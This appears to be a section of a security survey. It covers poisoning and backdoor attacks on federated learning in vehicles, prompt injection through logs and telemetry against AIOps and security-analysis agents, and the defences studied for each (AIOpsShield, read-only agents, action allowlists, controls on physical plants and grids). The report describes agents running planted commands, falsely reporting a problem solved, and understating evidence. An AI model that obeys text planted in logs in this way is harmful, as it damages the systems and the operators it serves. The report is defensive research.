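Google has now gone further with Gboard, in a system that Daly and colleagues describe. Instead of computing updates, phones encrypt training data and upload it to servers that use confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log for the exact programs that may process its data. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs, and the keys expire after a set time. The training program adds the noise, and outsiders can read its code to confirm this.

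Since the raw data leaves the phone, this is no longer federated learning in the usual sense. Google adopted a broader definition in 2024, based on people's control over their data and on which programs may use it.

The change made training faster and more private by Google's measure. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, out of 35.5 million that were available at some point. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast as before and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about as often.

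The privacy budget of the English model fell from 0.641 to 0.215 on the zCDP scale that Google uses. A standard formula converts a value *ρ* on this scale to an ε of at most *ρ* + 2√(*ρ* ln(1/δ)). With a δ of one in ten billion, ε falls from about 8.3 to 4.7. Even at 4.7, an attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that a phone took part could in theory become 99 per cent sure. Real attackers usually learn much less than the formula allows, but the guarantee alone is weaker than the threefold drop in *ρ* might suggest.

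Phone owners' privacy now depends more heavily on the hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current processors of this type have known limitations, and university teams with physical access have already broken some of the processors' protections, as an earlier section described. A successful attack on the new hardware could expose what people type, whereas a break-in at the server under the old system could expose updates.

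The training program could also look for false contributions, since it can read each one inside the hardware. Daly and colleagues tested privacy, speed and typing quality but report no test against poisoned uploads.

### Malicious updates in a driving simulator

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested several of these rules on simulated cars. They filmed traffic on a Baltimore highway with drones and built a simulator from the recordings. Ten software agents learned to control the acceleration and braking of cars in the middle of a line of traffic. The agents used reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for avoiding collisions. They sent their updates to a roadside server, which combined them into a shared model.

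Two of the ten agents were malicious and sent false updates. The table shows the percentage of more than 50,000 test scenarios that ended without a collision. SecApp is the defence that Zhang and colleagues designed.

| Attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Large random updates | 14 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MinMax: no farther from any honest update than honest ones are from each other | 13 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
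| MinSum: a similar limit on the total distance | 10 | 14 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
| "A little is enough": small changes that build up | 11 | 10 | 23 | 27 | 100 |
| Adaptive: full knowledge of the rule and of all honest updates | 14 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues tried ten attacks of this kind. The plain average failed against all ten, the median and the trimmed mean each withstood four, and Krum withstood three. The robust rules usually stopped crude attacks and failed against those that stayed close to the honest updates, as in the example with two attackers sending 1.4. In one test of the plain average, a car kept accelerating while the car in front braked sharply.

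SecApp first keeps the updates that are close to more than half of the others and picks the one nearest the centre of that group. It then averages only the updates that are not much farther from the previous round's result than this central one is. Unlike the other rules in the table, it uses the previous result as a reference point. SecApp prevented every collision when four out of ten agents were malicious, but performed much worse once more than half were.

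The defence depends heavily on where the limit for "close" is set. If the limit is ten times too strict, collisions occur in 18 per cent of scenarios even without an attack. If it is ten times too loose, the adaptive attack succeeds and only 36 per cent of scenarios end safely. Zhang and colleagues used a limit five times as large when they applied SecApp to storing popular content at mobile phone masts. An operator would have to find the right value for its own fleet without knowing which attack to expect.

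### Poisoned training data in connected cars

Attackers may control a car's data but not its software. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 100 cars, 94 of which had training data. The cars broadcast their position and speed to each other and trained a model to recognise malicious floods of these messages. With no central server, each car averaged its model with those of its neighbours.

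The attackers planted a backdoor triggered by a particular position. When a car trained alone, poisoning a tenth of the data was enough to make the model accept 94 per cent of triggered malicious messages as harmless. When the cars trained together, attacking 10 of them fooled the models just over 20 per cent of the time on average, and the attackers needed 70 cars to reach 90 per cent.

In a simpler attack, the attackers relabelled all the malicious messages on some of the cars as harmless. They chose the cars in the largest connected groups.

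| Cars attacked | Share of the 94 cars with data | Malicious messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 47 | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 70 | 74 per cent | 84 per cent |

Even plain averaging gave some protection against the backdoor, but two malicious agents out of ten defeated it in the driving simulator. This is probably because the attacked cars trained normally on false data and sent updates of ordinary size, so the other cars' updates diluted theirs, while the agents in the simulator could send any numbers. Secure boot and attestation are therefore useful in federated learning, because they make it harder for attackers to do more than falsify a device's data.

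In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) tested a less visible attack on the same kind of messages. The attackers left every label unchanged but altered 10 per cent of the harmless messages on each compromised car, so that the most informative values matched extreme values from malicious messages. The model learned to treat those values as harmless. The attack succeeded more often as more cars were compromised, while accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed.

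In the proposed defence, each car checks its own messages labelled harmless before training. It gives a message a higher suspicion score if it resembles malicious messages, if its nearest neighbours in the data are malicious, or if it has many near-identical copies. The car relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and deletes some of the rest. This kept the attack's success low without reducing ordinary accuracy.

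The test probably overstates how well the defence works. The simulated attack wrote the same values into every altered message, which makes duplicates easy to find, but a real attacker could vary them. The check also runs on the compromised car itself, so it works only if the attacker can change the data but not switch off the check. It may also relabel a car's unusual but honest messages as malicious, as in the cold-climate problem.

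### How simulated fleets differ from real ones

These experiments share simplifications that limit what an operator can conclude from them. The drivers in the highway simulator controlled only acceleration, on variations of one stretch of road. Zhang and colleagues cite a requirement that a driving system avoid collisions in at least 99.95 per cent of validation scenarios, or all but 25 in 50,000. SecApp met that requirement, but the scenarios involved no steering, and its developers say they have tried it on only two kinds of system.

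The studies of safety messages and *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) also rely on the same simulated dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between results from separate fleets would be.

The share of attackers is the hardest assumption to judge. Twenty per cent means two attackers among ten agents, but about 2.4 million among the 11.8 million phones used to train one of Google's English models. An attacker controlling 10,000 of those phones would have five or six in an average training round of 6,500. Valadi and colleagues cite work by Shejwalkar and others, who found that several well-known poisoning attacks did much less damage under realistic training conditions.

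A small share of the devices can still make up a large share of the participants in a training round. Gboard's old system was more likely to choose phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, which would have favored an attacker who kept phones plugged in all night. A timer on each phone limited this advantage.

Small rounds can also lack an honest majority by chance. If 20 per cent of a fleet is malicious and the server picks ten cars at random, at least half of the ten will be malicious in about 3.3 per cent of rounds. Over the 2,000 rounds of the driving experiment, that would be about 66 rounds. The experiment avoided this because the same ten agents took part every time. With 100 cars per round, malicious cars would almost never make up half the group.

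Attackers can also invent participants. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes filtering updates from cars with Krum and the median, but does not test the design. It also warns of Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles. If a server counts each identity as a participant, a few hundred fake cars could outnumber the honest ones, and both filtering rules depend on an honest majority. Tying each identity to a key in a physical security chip makes fake cars expensive to create, but an attacker who takes over the manufacturer's back end could still enrol as many as needed.

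The experiments with two malicious agents out of ten are more realistic for a group of ten hospitals that train a model together, because an attacker who breaks into two of them controls 20 per cent of the participants. The hospitals can sign contracts, audit each other's training software and call each other about an odd update, which a phone maker can't do with millions of customers. They also have more to lose from a robust rule, because it may reject unusual updates, and a children's hospital may be the only one in the group with patients like its own.

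## Protecting language models that read logs and alerts

The servers behind a company's AI model also produce telemetry, and companies have begun giving it to language models that look for the causes of faults and sometimes repair them. Unlike a charging reading, this telemetry contains sentences, and outsiders can write some of them.

### How a visitor's words reach the model

Staff who run servers use three kinds of telemetry. Logs record individual events, such as a failed login. Metrics are measurements over time, such as errors per minute. A trace follows one request from program to program and shows where it slowed down or stopped.

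An agent is a program that lets a language model use software tools over many steps. Using agents and other AI to run computer systems is called AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. An agent typically starts when an alert goes off, when someone files a ticket, or at set times. It requests logs, metrics and traces, decides what to look up next, and after several rounds names a cause and a repair. A staff member or an agent then carries out the repair. Security teams use similar models to sort alerts, summarise suspicious activity and recommend a response.

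Suppose a visitor to the delivery company's parcel-tracking website types a sentence into the box for the parcel number. The website finds no such parcel, returns an error and logs it with the sentence, because staff may need to know what caused it. Attempted usernames, web addresses and the browser's description of itself enter logs in the same way. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that when a provider records such fields faithfully, as it should, it passes an outsider's words to every later reader of the log.

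When a language model reads the visitor's sentence, it receives it in the same stream of text as the company's instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart. The visitor can therefore attempt prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to make it act against its user's purpose. This requires no password or break-in.

### The AIOpsDoom study

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tests how easily such text can steer a repair agent. The attacker has no account on the target system and doesn't know which model it uses, which inputs reach the logs, or whether a person approves repairs. A tool called AIOpsDoom finds a website's public pages and forms and sends them faulty requests, causing errors that carry the attacker's text into the telemetry. These errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent. The planted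 text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and a matching repair that would weaken the system.

The researchers used three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs and two OpenAI models. They tested three harmful repairs that an attacker might want the agent to make: adding an untrusted source of software, going back to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of the 180 runs. The rate was 96 per cent with GPT-4o, from 2024, and 84 per cent with GPT-4.1, from 2025. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand.

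The attack worked least often on the hotel site, at 82 per cent. There the attacker's text reached only the traces, as part of a web address, and standard URL encoding garbled it. When agents started on a schedule instead of after an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

Ten well-known prompt injections, which tell a model to ignore its instructions or play a role, all failed in the set-up most favourable to AIOpsDoom. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious.

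Injection filters, which are separate programs that scan text before the agent reads it, did much worse. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of AIOpsDoom's text, and a research method called DataSentinel flagged 15 per cent. None of them raised a false alarm on clean telemetry. Koetzle and Pasquini explain in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* that the filters were trained on very different attacks. A false diagnosis doesn't ask the agent to abandon its task, so a filter that looks for such requests misses it.

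### Results on newer models

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted 32 texts in realistic cloud telemetry and, in April 2026, tested each of eight models five times on every text. The models had tools for reading data and running commands, and the test software intercepted any command before it could do harm. One version of the instructions allowed the model to fix problems, and another told it to report its findings without making repairs. The table gives the percentage of the 160 trials in which the first dangerous command was the planted one.

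| Model | Allowed to make repairs | Told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran a different risky command in 19.4 per cent of the trials where it could make repairs. It ran none in the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably affected its behaviour. Of the 32 planted texts, the filter that Google offers to cloud customers caught none and Microsoft's caught one, although both detected the same texts without the surrounding log.

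Four months later, the security firm Tenet got a very different result with the same model. At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, it demonstrated an attack that worked 90 per cent of the time on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. A Cloudflare firewall blocked the attacker's request and logged it word for word. When an employee of the targeted company asked the agent to review blocked requests, the agent pointed the company's web address at the attacker's server and reported the problem solved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

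The two tests used different agents, but the attackers' preparation probably matters more. Shah wrote a fixed set of texts in advance, whereas Tenet describes using one AI session to rework an attack after each refusal until another session accepted it. Tenet sells protection for agents, so it has a reason to look for the worst case, but real attackers also have reason to look for it. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most of twelve published defences failed against more than 90 per cent of attacks once the attacker adapted to them, although the failure rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

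Newer models seem to resist planted instructions better than planted falsehoods. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested agents running GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on simulated office tasks. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of cases. False data succeeded in 22.2 to 50 per cent of cases against every defence but one, described later in this section. AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses resemble the false data more than the instructions. Companies have since replaced many of the models in these tests, so the exact rates will soon be out of date.

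Criminals already use prompt injection in intrusions. In March 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, dealt with a group that had used it against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

### Hiding an attack from the security team

An attacker may want a security team's model to do nothing. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. Some of the planted texts are meant to conceal the attacker's activity, and others to create false alarms, which could keep staff busy elsewhere. The rest try to extract information or take over what the model writes.

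Across three commercial models, the attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average and 88.2 per cent at most. Attacks split across several log entries, to evade filters that check one entry at a time, still succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filters, stricter instructions and output checks. This cut successful attacks by 90.4 per cent, but 8.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded. An outsider can send as many failed requests as the server will accept. If each attempt had an independent 8.4 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would give about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

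In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how much each kind of defence helps. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so their results are more useful for comparing tasks and defences than for predicting current rates. They tried four kinds of planted text on 120 malicious log entries per test. The table shows the percentage of entries on which the most successful kind worked.

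| Defence | Classifying an event | Summarising it | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 96 | 39 |
| Labels that mark fields as untrusted data | 17 | 75 | 37 |
| Labels, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22 | 35 | 21 |
| Labels, plus a fixed choice of answers | 33 | 38 | 20 |

Labels helped a great deal with classification and much less with summaries. In a summary, the model chooses what to mention, and the attacker's texts that succeeded usually made it omit the attack or play it down without calling the event harmless. A monitoring program that searched only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases. Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers prevents unexpected output, but the attacker's text can still influence which answer it picks.

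The average attack success rate across all four kinds of text and all three tasks fell from 26.6 per cent without a defence to 11.8 per cent with the last defence. Those averages include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which a real attacker would stop using.

### Removing outsiders' words

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which replaces the words that outsiders supplied in the telemetry before the agent reads it, so the defence doesn't have to decide which text is malicious.

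Before deploying the agent, the operator runs AIOpsDoom's tool against the application with a harmless marker as the text. AIOpsShield then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker to find the fields that an outsider can fill. A language model writes a template for each type of entry, showing which part is untrusted. The operator should check these templates by hand. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

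When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a placeholder, such as "User#12" for a username. The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one unknown user caused 500 errors. The original log stays unchanged for staff and investigators.

The researchers repeated their attacks with the shield in place, and none succeeded. To see whether the shield hurt normal performance, they also ran an agent three times on each of 12 fault-handling tasks, with no attack. It solved 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 with it. In the nine runs that required a repair, it succeeded four times either way. This is good evidence that the shield doesn't severely impair an agent, but 36 runs are too few to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points. The tasks also covered only two faults, a wrong network port and an unregistered database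 user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed.

Some faults depend on the text that AIOpsShield hides. For example, the delivery company's address form might crash whenever a customer's name contains an accented letter. An agent that sees only "User#12" and "User#31" can't find what the names have in common. The company could let AIOpsShield pass on fixed properties of the hidden text, such as its length and whether it contains accented letters, and leave reading the text itself to a person.

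Security teams have a harder problem, because the outsider's text is often the evidence of the attack. If software removes that text, an analyst can't recognise an attempt to break into a database. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a telemetry format that keeps untrusted text apart from the structured facts the agent normally reads. All 50 attempted injections against each version of the format failed, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

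AIOpsShield also misses any field that the set-up run didn't reach, and an attacker who can alter the agent's tools doesn't need the logs. The operator should repeat the set-up whenever the application changes and test the complete route from website to agent, because programs along the way may shorten or drop some fields. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at DEF CON, catalogues the attacker-written fields that reach a working company's log system.

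### Separating reading from acting

Operators can't leave this problem to their suppliers. After the security firm LevelBlue demonstrated an injection attack on a Microsoft product through Windows event logs, Microsoft judged that the flaw didn't need an immediate fix. Tenet reported its findings to the three companies whose platforms it had used, and says they fixed what they could but acknowledge that they can't remove the underlying weakness on their side.

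One rule of thumb, which SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* calls the "Rule of Two", is that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. An agent that diagnoses faults from logs already processes untrusted input and usually accesses sensitive systems, so it shouldn't change anything outside itself. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) advises companies to keep log-reading agents read-only and to give each one its own account with as few rights as possible.

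The company has to enforce this outside the model. In Shah's test, telling the agent not to make repairs worked for most models, but Llama still ran the planted command in 30 per cent of trials. If the agent has no tool for running commands, it can't run one planted in the text it reads.

Account rights alone are too broad, however. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) describes an agent investigating why a computing job failed in one project. A poisoned log could lead it to read a second project that the same user is allowed to open, and the system would record only permitted activity. The company should therefore issue credentials that cover only the task and expire when it ends.

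Separation also fails if the acting agent accepts whatever the reading agent reports. In another Tenet demonstration, the AI of Sentry, an error-tracking service, read a fake error report and passed on the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding. The coding agent that received it ran the attacker's code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text should also be labeled "untrusted".

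### A short list of permitted repairs

A company that wants automatic repairs can let the agent choose from a list and have an ordinary program check the choice. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security system built this way, in which one component screens the telemetry and a separate validator checks each proposed action. The delivery company's list might be:

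| Repair | What the agent chooses | What the company fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | The service, from a list | At most two restarts an hour |
| Return to an earlier release | The service, from a list | Only the last approved release, if it has no known serious flaw |
| Add servers | How many, up to five | A daily spending limit |
| Change software sources, accounts, security settings or web addresses | Nothing | Staff only |

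This list would have blocked all three of AIOpsDoom's harmful repairs. An attacker could still provoke a pointless restart, but the hourly limit keeps that from becoming an outage. Limits also help when there is no attacker. In one of Mandiant's cases, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000.

The list of approved destinations has to specify exact targets, such as individual accounts. Mandiant's testers got a company's AI assistant to copy internal code to an outside account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The company had approved GitHub as a destination but had not limited the assistant to the company's own accounts there.

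A strict version of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, was the only defence that stopped every false-data attack on GPT-5.2. The model proposes actions, and fixed rules outside the model decide whether to run them. No mainstream agent product had adopted the design when SC Media published its article on the trifecta. Ariel Assaraf, head of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a three-level version that is simpler to build in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026). Read requests may go through automatically, changes may need approval, and the program can block destructive actions entirely. Such rules leave some unusual faults for staff to fix. Where an agent's repairs could move machinery, the company needs the stricter limits covered in the next section.

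### Confirming the diagnosis elsewhere

Before any repair, the agent or a second program should check the claimed cause against a source that an outsider can't write to. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence, does this for events involving user accounts and certificates. It directly queries the servers that manage them to confirm or correct conclusions drawn from the logs.

Checking logs against another source helps only if that source provides independent evidence of what caused the fault. In the AIOpsDoom attack, the error count did rise because the attacker had caused the errors. An agent that compared the logs with the metrics would have found that they agreed, much as false meter readings on a grid can agree with each other. The metrics confirmed the fault but not its cause. If a log entry gives an outdated web server as the cause, the company can check the supplier's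 documentation, or apply the proposed repair to an isolated copy of the system and repeat the failed requests. In this attack, the errors would continue because the requested pages never existed.

### When a person approves a false repair

Many of these recommendations rely on a person to approve the agent's proposal. Pasquini and colleagues designed their harmful repairs to look like ordinary maintenance to that person, and the agents then made them more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had never supplied, and used it to support a false diagnosis in the explanation the reviewer would have read.

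The explanation may also lack the evidence a reviewer would need. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on eleven models investigate 370 simulated intrusion cases. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3 per cent of the attack actions that could be established from the logs, but the records they cited in their reports supported only 25 per cent.

Habit makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer approves ten proposed repairs a day and one proposal in 200 is false. The reviewer will see about one false proposal a month, after about 199 sound ones, and it will look much like the others.

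Approval works better when the reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's summary. The screen can show the exact change, the original log entries with text written by outsiders highlighted, and the result of the independent check. The reviewer can then see when the only support for a repair is a sentence that someone typed into a parcel search. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend making the model cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless.

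If planted text makes the model dismiss an alert, human review of its proposed actions won't catch the error, because the model proposes nothing to review. A company should send every severe alert to staff whatever the model concludes, and have them recheck a random sample of the alerts it dismissed.

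## Limiting what a model can do to physical equipment

A model that runs a pump too fast can burst a pipe, and staff can't undo that damage the way they can bring back a server that an agent restarted by mistake. Operators who let a model influence machinery therefore need limits that work even when the model's output is wrong or an attacker has chosen it.

The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies ask operators of plants and utilities to understand the risks of AI, check whether they need it, decide who is responsible for it, and build in human oversight and fail-safes, which bring equipment to a safe state when a component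 fails or staff can't trust it.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often sort a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which gives each one a level based on its distance from the machinery. The agencies use it to show where different kinds of AI usually run.

| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Source of training data |
| 1 | Controllers that run one machine or process | Small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
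| 2 | Screens and supervisory systems for one production line | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, including databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, potentially working on exported data |

Models at the upper levels can be larger, but they are also closer to the internet and to text that outsiders write. A command from Level 4 should have to pass through several systems before it moves a valve. Home batteries lack this protection because the manufacturer's cloud service sends them commands without going through a control room.

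### Sending data out without a way back in

Suppose a water utility wants a cloud model to predict pump failures. The simplest method is to give the cloud service a login to the plant's database so that it can fetch readings whenever it needs them. Anyone who takes over the cloud service can then use that login too, at any time.

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer push-based transfer, in which a computer inside the plant opens the connection and sends out selected readings. The readings go to a staging server outside the control network, where staff can audit what leaves and the cloud model reads the copy. The model needs no account inside the plant, so the firewall can refuse every connection that starts outside.

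An ordinary push connection still carries replies, and an attacker might exploit a flaw in the program that receives them. A data diode, a one-way hardware link, also blocks those replies. The plant can also send less data, such as hourly averages instead of raw readings. The agencies warn that pressures and flow rates can reveal what a plant is doing, and that a model trained on them may retain this information longer than the plant would.

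The model's recommendations return by a different route, through a maintenance planner who reads them and enters any repair in the plant's normal schedule. This works well for slow decisions, as in the agencies' example of a model that should detect generator failures 30 days in advance, but not for a model that adjusts a pump every minute. In that case, the utility can run a small model inside the plant and bring in new versions only as signed files that staff have tested.

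### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The models can invent plausible but false information, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Staff can rarely trace the reasons for an output, and the answer may come too late for equipment with strict timing. Outsiders can also use prompt injection to influence the decision.

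The agencies cite no test results for this advice. Language models have improved since December 2025, and developers can turn off much of their randomness, but it remains very hard to prove that one is reliable enough for a safety function. If the function may fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies, an engineer needs about 3,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the model meets that limit. The engineer has to repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model, and they would still reveal little about inputs that an attacker designs to cause a failure. By comparison, a technician can test a pressure switch in minutes because it has one input and one threshold.

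### From a model's output to a pump

The numbers in this example are invented. A utility's model sets the speed of a pump that fills a water tower, so that the pump runs mostly when electricity is cheap. The pump is running at 50 per cent of full speed when the model, through a fault or an attack, requests 100 per cent.

The request first reaches a controller that runs ordinary code and allows only speeds of 30 to 80 per cent. Rejecting the request is safer than trimming it to 80, because a request so far out of range suggests that something is wrong with the model. The controller therefore keeps the current speed and alerts staff. After several bad requests, it returns to the simple tank-level control that the utility used before. The agencies similarly advise operators to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI.

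A fixed range doesn't catch every dangerous command. A speed of 75 per cent may be safe with a valve open and dangerous with it closed, so the controller should also check the valve's position, using a sensor that the model can't influence.

The next control limits changes in pump speed to 2 percentage points a minute. If the pump is running at 50 per cent and the model requests 80, the change takes 15 minutes. The limit also applies to slowing down, because a sudden drop in speed can send a pressure wave through the pipes. A cap on starts per hour prevents an attacker from wearing out the motor by repeatedly switching it on and off within the allowed range.

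Any speed above 70 per cent needs an operator's approval. Because of the rate limit, the operator has 10 minutes to decide before the pump reaches that speed.

An independent safety controller has its own pressure sensor and cuts the pump's power if the pressure gets too high, whatever the other systems command. It should share no network, sensor or login with them. A switch on the pump's panel blocks all remote commands so that a technician can run the pump by hand.

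An attacker might control the model, or might have stolen an operator's account. The limits do not work equally well in both cases.

| Limit | Attacker controls the model | Attacker has an operator's account |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | Blocks extreme values, but not harmful ones within the range | Fails if the account can edit the range |
| Rate limit | Slows a harmful change without stopping it | Fails if the account can edit the limit |
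| Human approval | Works if the operator checks other evidence | Fails, because the attacker can approve the command |
| Independent safety controller | Works | Works if nobody can reprogram it remotely |
| Manual fallback | Works once staff notice the problem | Works if the local switch overrides remote commands |

The stolen account is usually the more serious problem. In the earlier pressure alarm example, the attacker raised the limit, so operators' accounts should not be able to change limits. The utility could require an engineer to turn a physical key on the controller before anyone changes a limit, though this slows legitimate changes. For the riskiest commands, it can require approval from a second person with a separate account.

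Human approval can also fail if the attacker falsifies the readings on the operator's screen. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or what they can see and hear at the machine.

### Why 100,000 small devices can endanger a grid

A home battery that charges at its normal 5 kilowatts passes every check in the pump example, but many batteries charging at once can endanger the grid. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz, or 60 in North America. If it falls too far, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to restore the balance. If that isn't enough, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse.

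Grid operators rely on customers making separate decisions. Suppose 100,000 batteries each have an even chance of charging at 5 kilowatts or being idle. If each battery acts independently, total demand averages 250 megawatts and typically varies by less than 1 megawatt. Someone who controls all of them can move demand from zero to 500 megawatts at once. If the batteries can also supply the grid at the same rate, switching them from charging to discharging changes the load by 1,000 megawatts.

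A fleet of this size already exists. On 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of 535 megawatts from 7 to 9 p.m. in a planned test, according to pv magazine's *100000 residential batteries in California tested as one distributed power plant* (2025). Sunrun coordinated two-thirds of them and Tesla the rest. *Assessing VPP Performance Impacts of a Test Event in California* (2025), by the consultancy Brattle, used five-minute telemetry from the two companies to measure the effect. A later Brattle analysis put the reduction at 539 megawatts, about 1.9 per cent of the grid's net peak demand. The test helped the grid, but an attacker with the same control over the batteries would be dangerous.

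A rate limit reduces the danger. If each battery may change its power by at most 1 per cent of its maximum per step, or 50 watts, the largest change across the fleet is:

100,000 × 5 kW × 0.01 = 5 MW per step

The time between steps matters as much as their size. With one step a second, the fleet still reaches 500 megawatts in 100 seconds. With one step a minute, it takes 100 minutes. After 15 minutes, by which time grid staff in Sweden, for example, can bring in manual reserves, its power has changed by only 75 megawatts.

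Each battery has to enforce the limit itself, using its own clock, because an attacker who controls the manufacturer's server can remove a limit enforced there. The limit should also cover remote commands to switch off, since 100,000 batteries stopping together is as sudden a change as 100,000 starting. A battery that detects a fault in itself must still be able to disconnect immediately. The manufacturer should keep the limit in separate software from the charging model and sign the two with different keys, so that a malicious model update can't change the limit.

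### Simulated attacks on the grid

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who switches on many air conditioners or water heaters at once. In a model grid with nine buses and 315 megawatts of demand, raising demand by about 30 per cent, which would take about 90,000 air conditioners, made all the generators disconnect. In a simulation using data from the Polish grid's 2008 summer peak, an increase of only 1 per cent started a chain of 263 line failures that affected 86 per cent of demand.

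Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that the earlier study left out important protections. Its frequency simulation had no automatic disconnection of customers, and its line simulation removed any overloaded line immediately, whereas real equipment tolerates some overload for a time. They added these features and simulated a real North American grid of more than 5,000 buses, which they left unnamed at the operator's request.

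| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1 per cent (823 MW) | About 820,000 | Frequency falls from 60 to 59.875 hertz, and no protection has to act |
| Up 10 per cent (8,227 MW) | Over 8 million | Equipment cuts off 5 per cent of demand, and the frequency stabilises |
| Up 30 per cent | About 24 million | The grid splits into parts with different frequencies, and up to 25 per cent of demand loses power |
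| Down 30 per cent | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects, and the frequency returns close to 60 hertz |

None of these attacks caused a complete blackout. Huang and colleagues found the Polish result surprising because operators must keep a grid able to survive the sudden loss of any single component. Texas, for instance, holds at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, nearly 4 per cent of its peak demand. The researchers suggest that the simulated Polish grid didn't meet the single-component standard.

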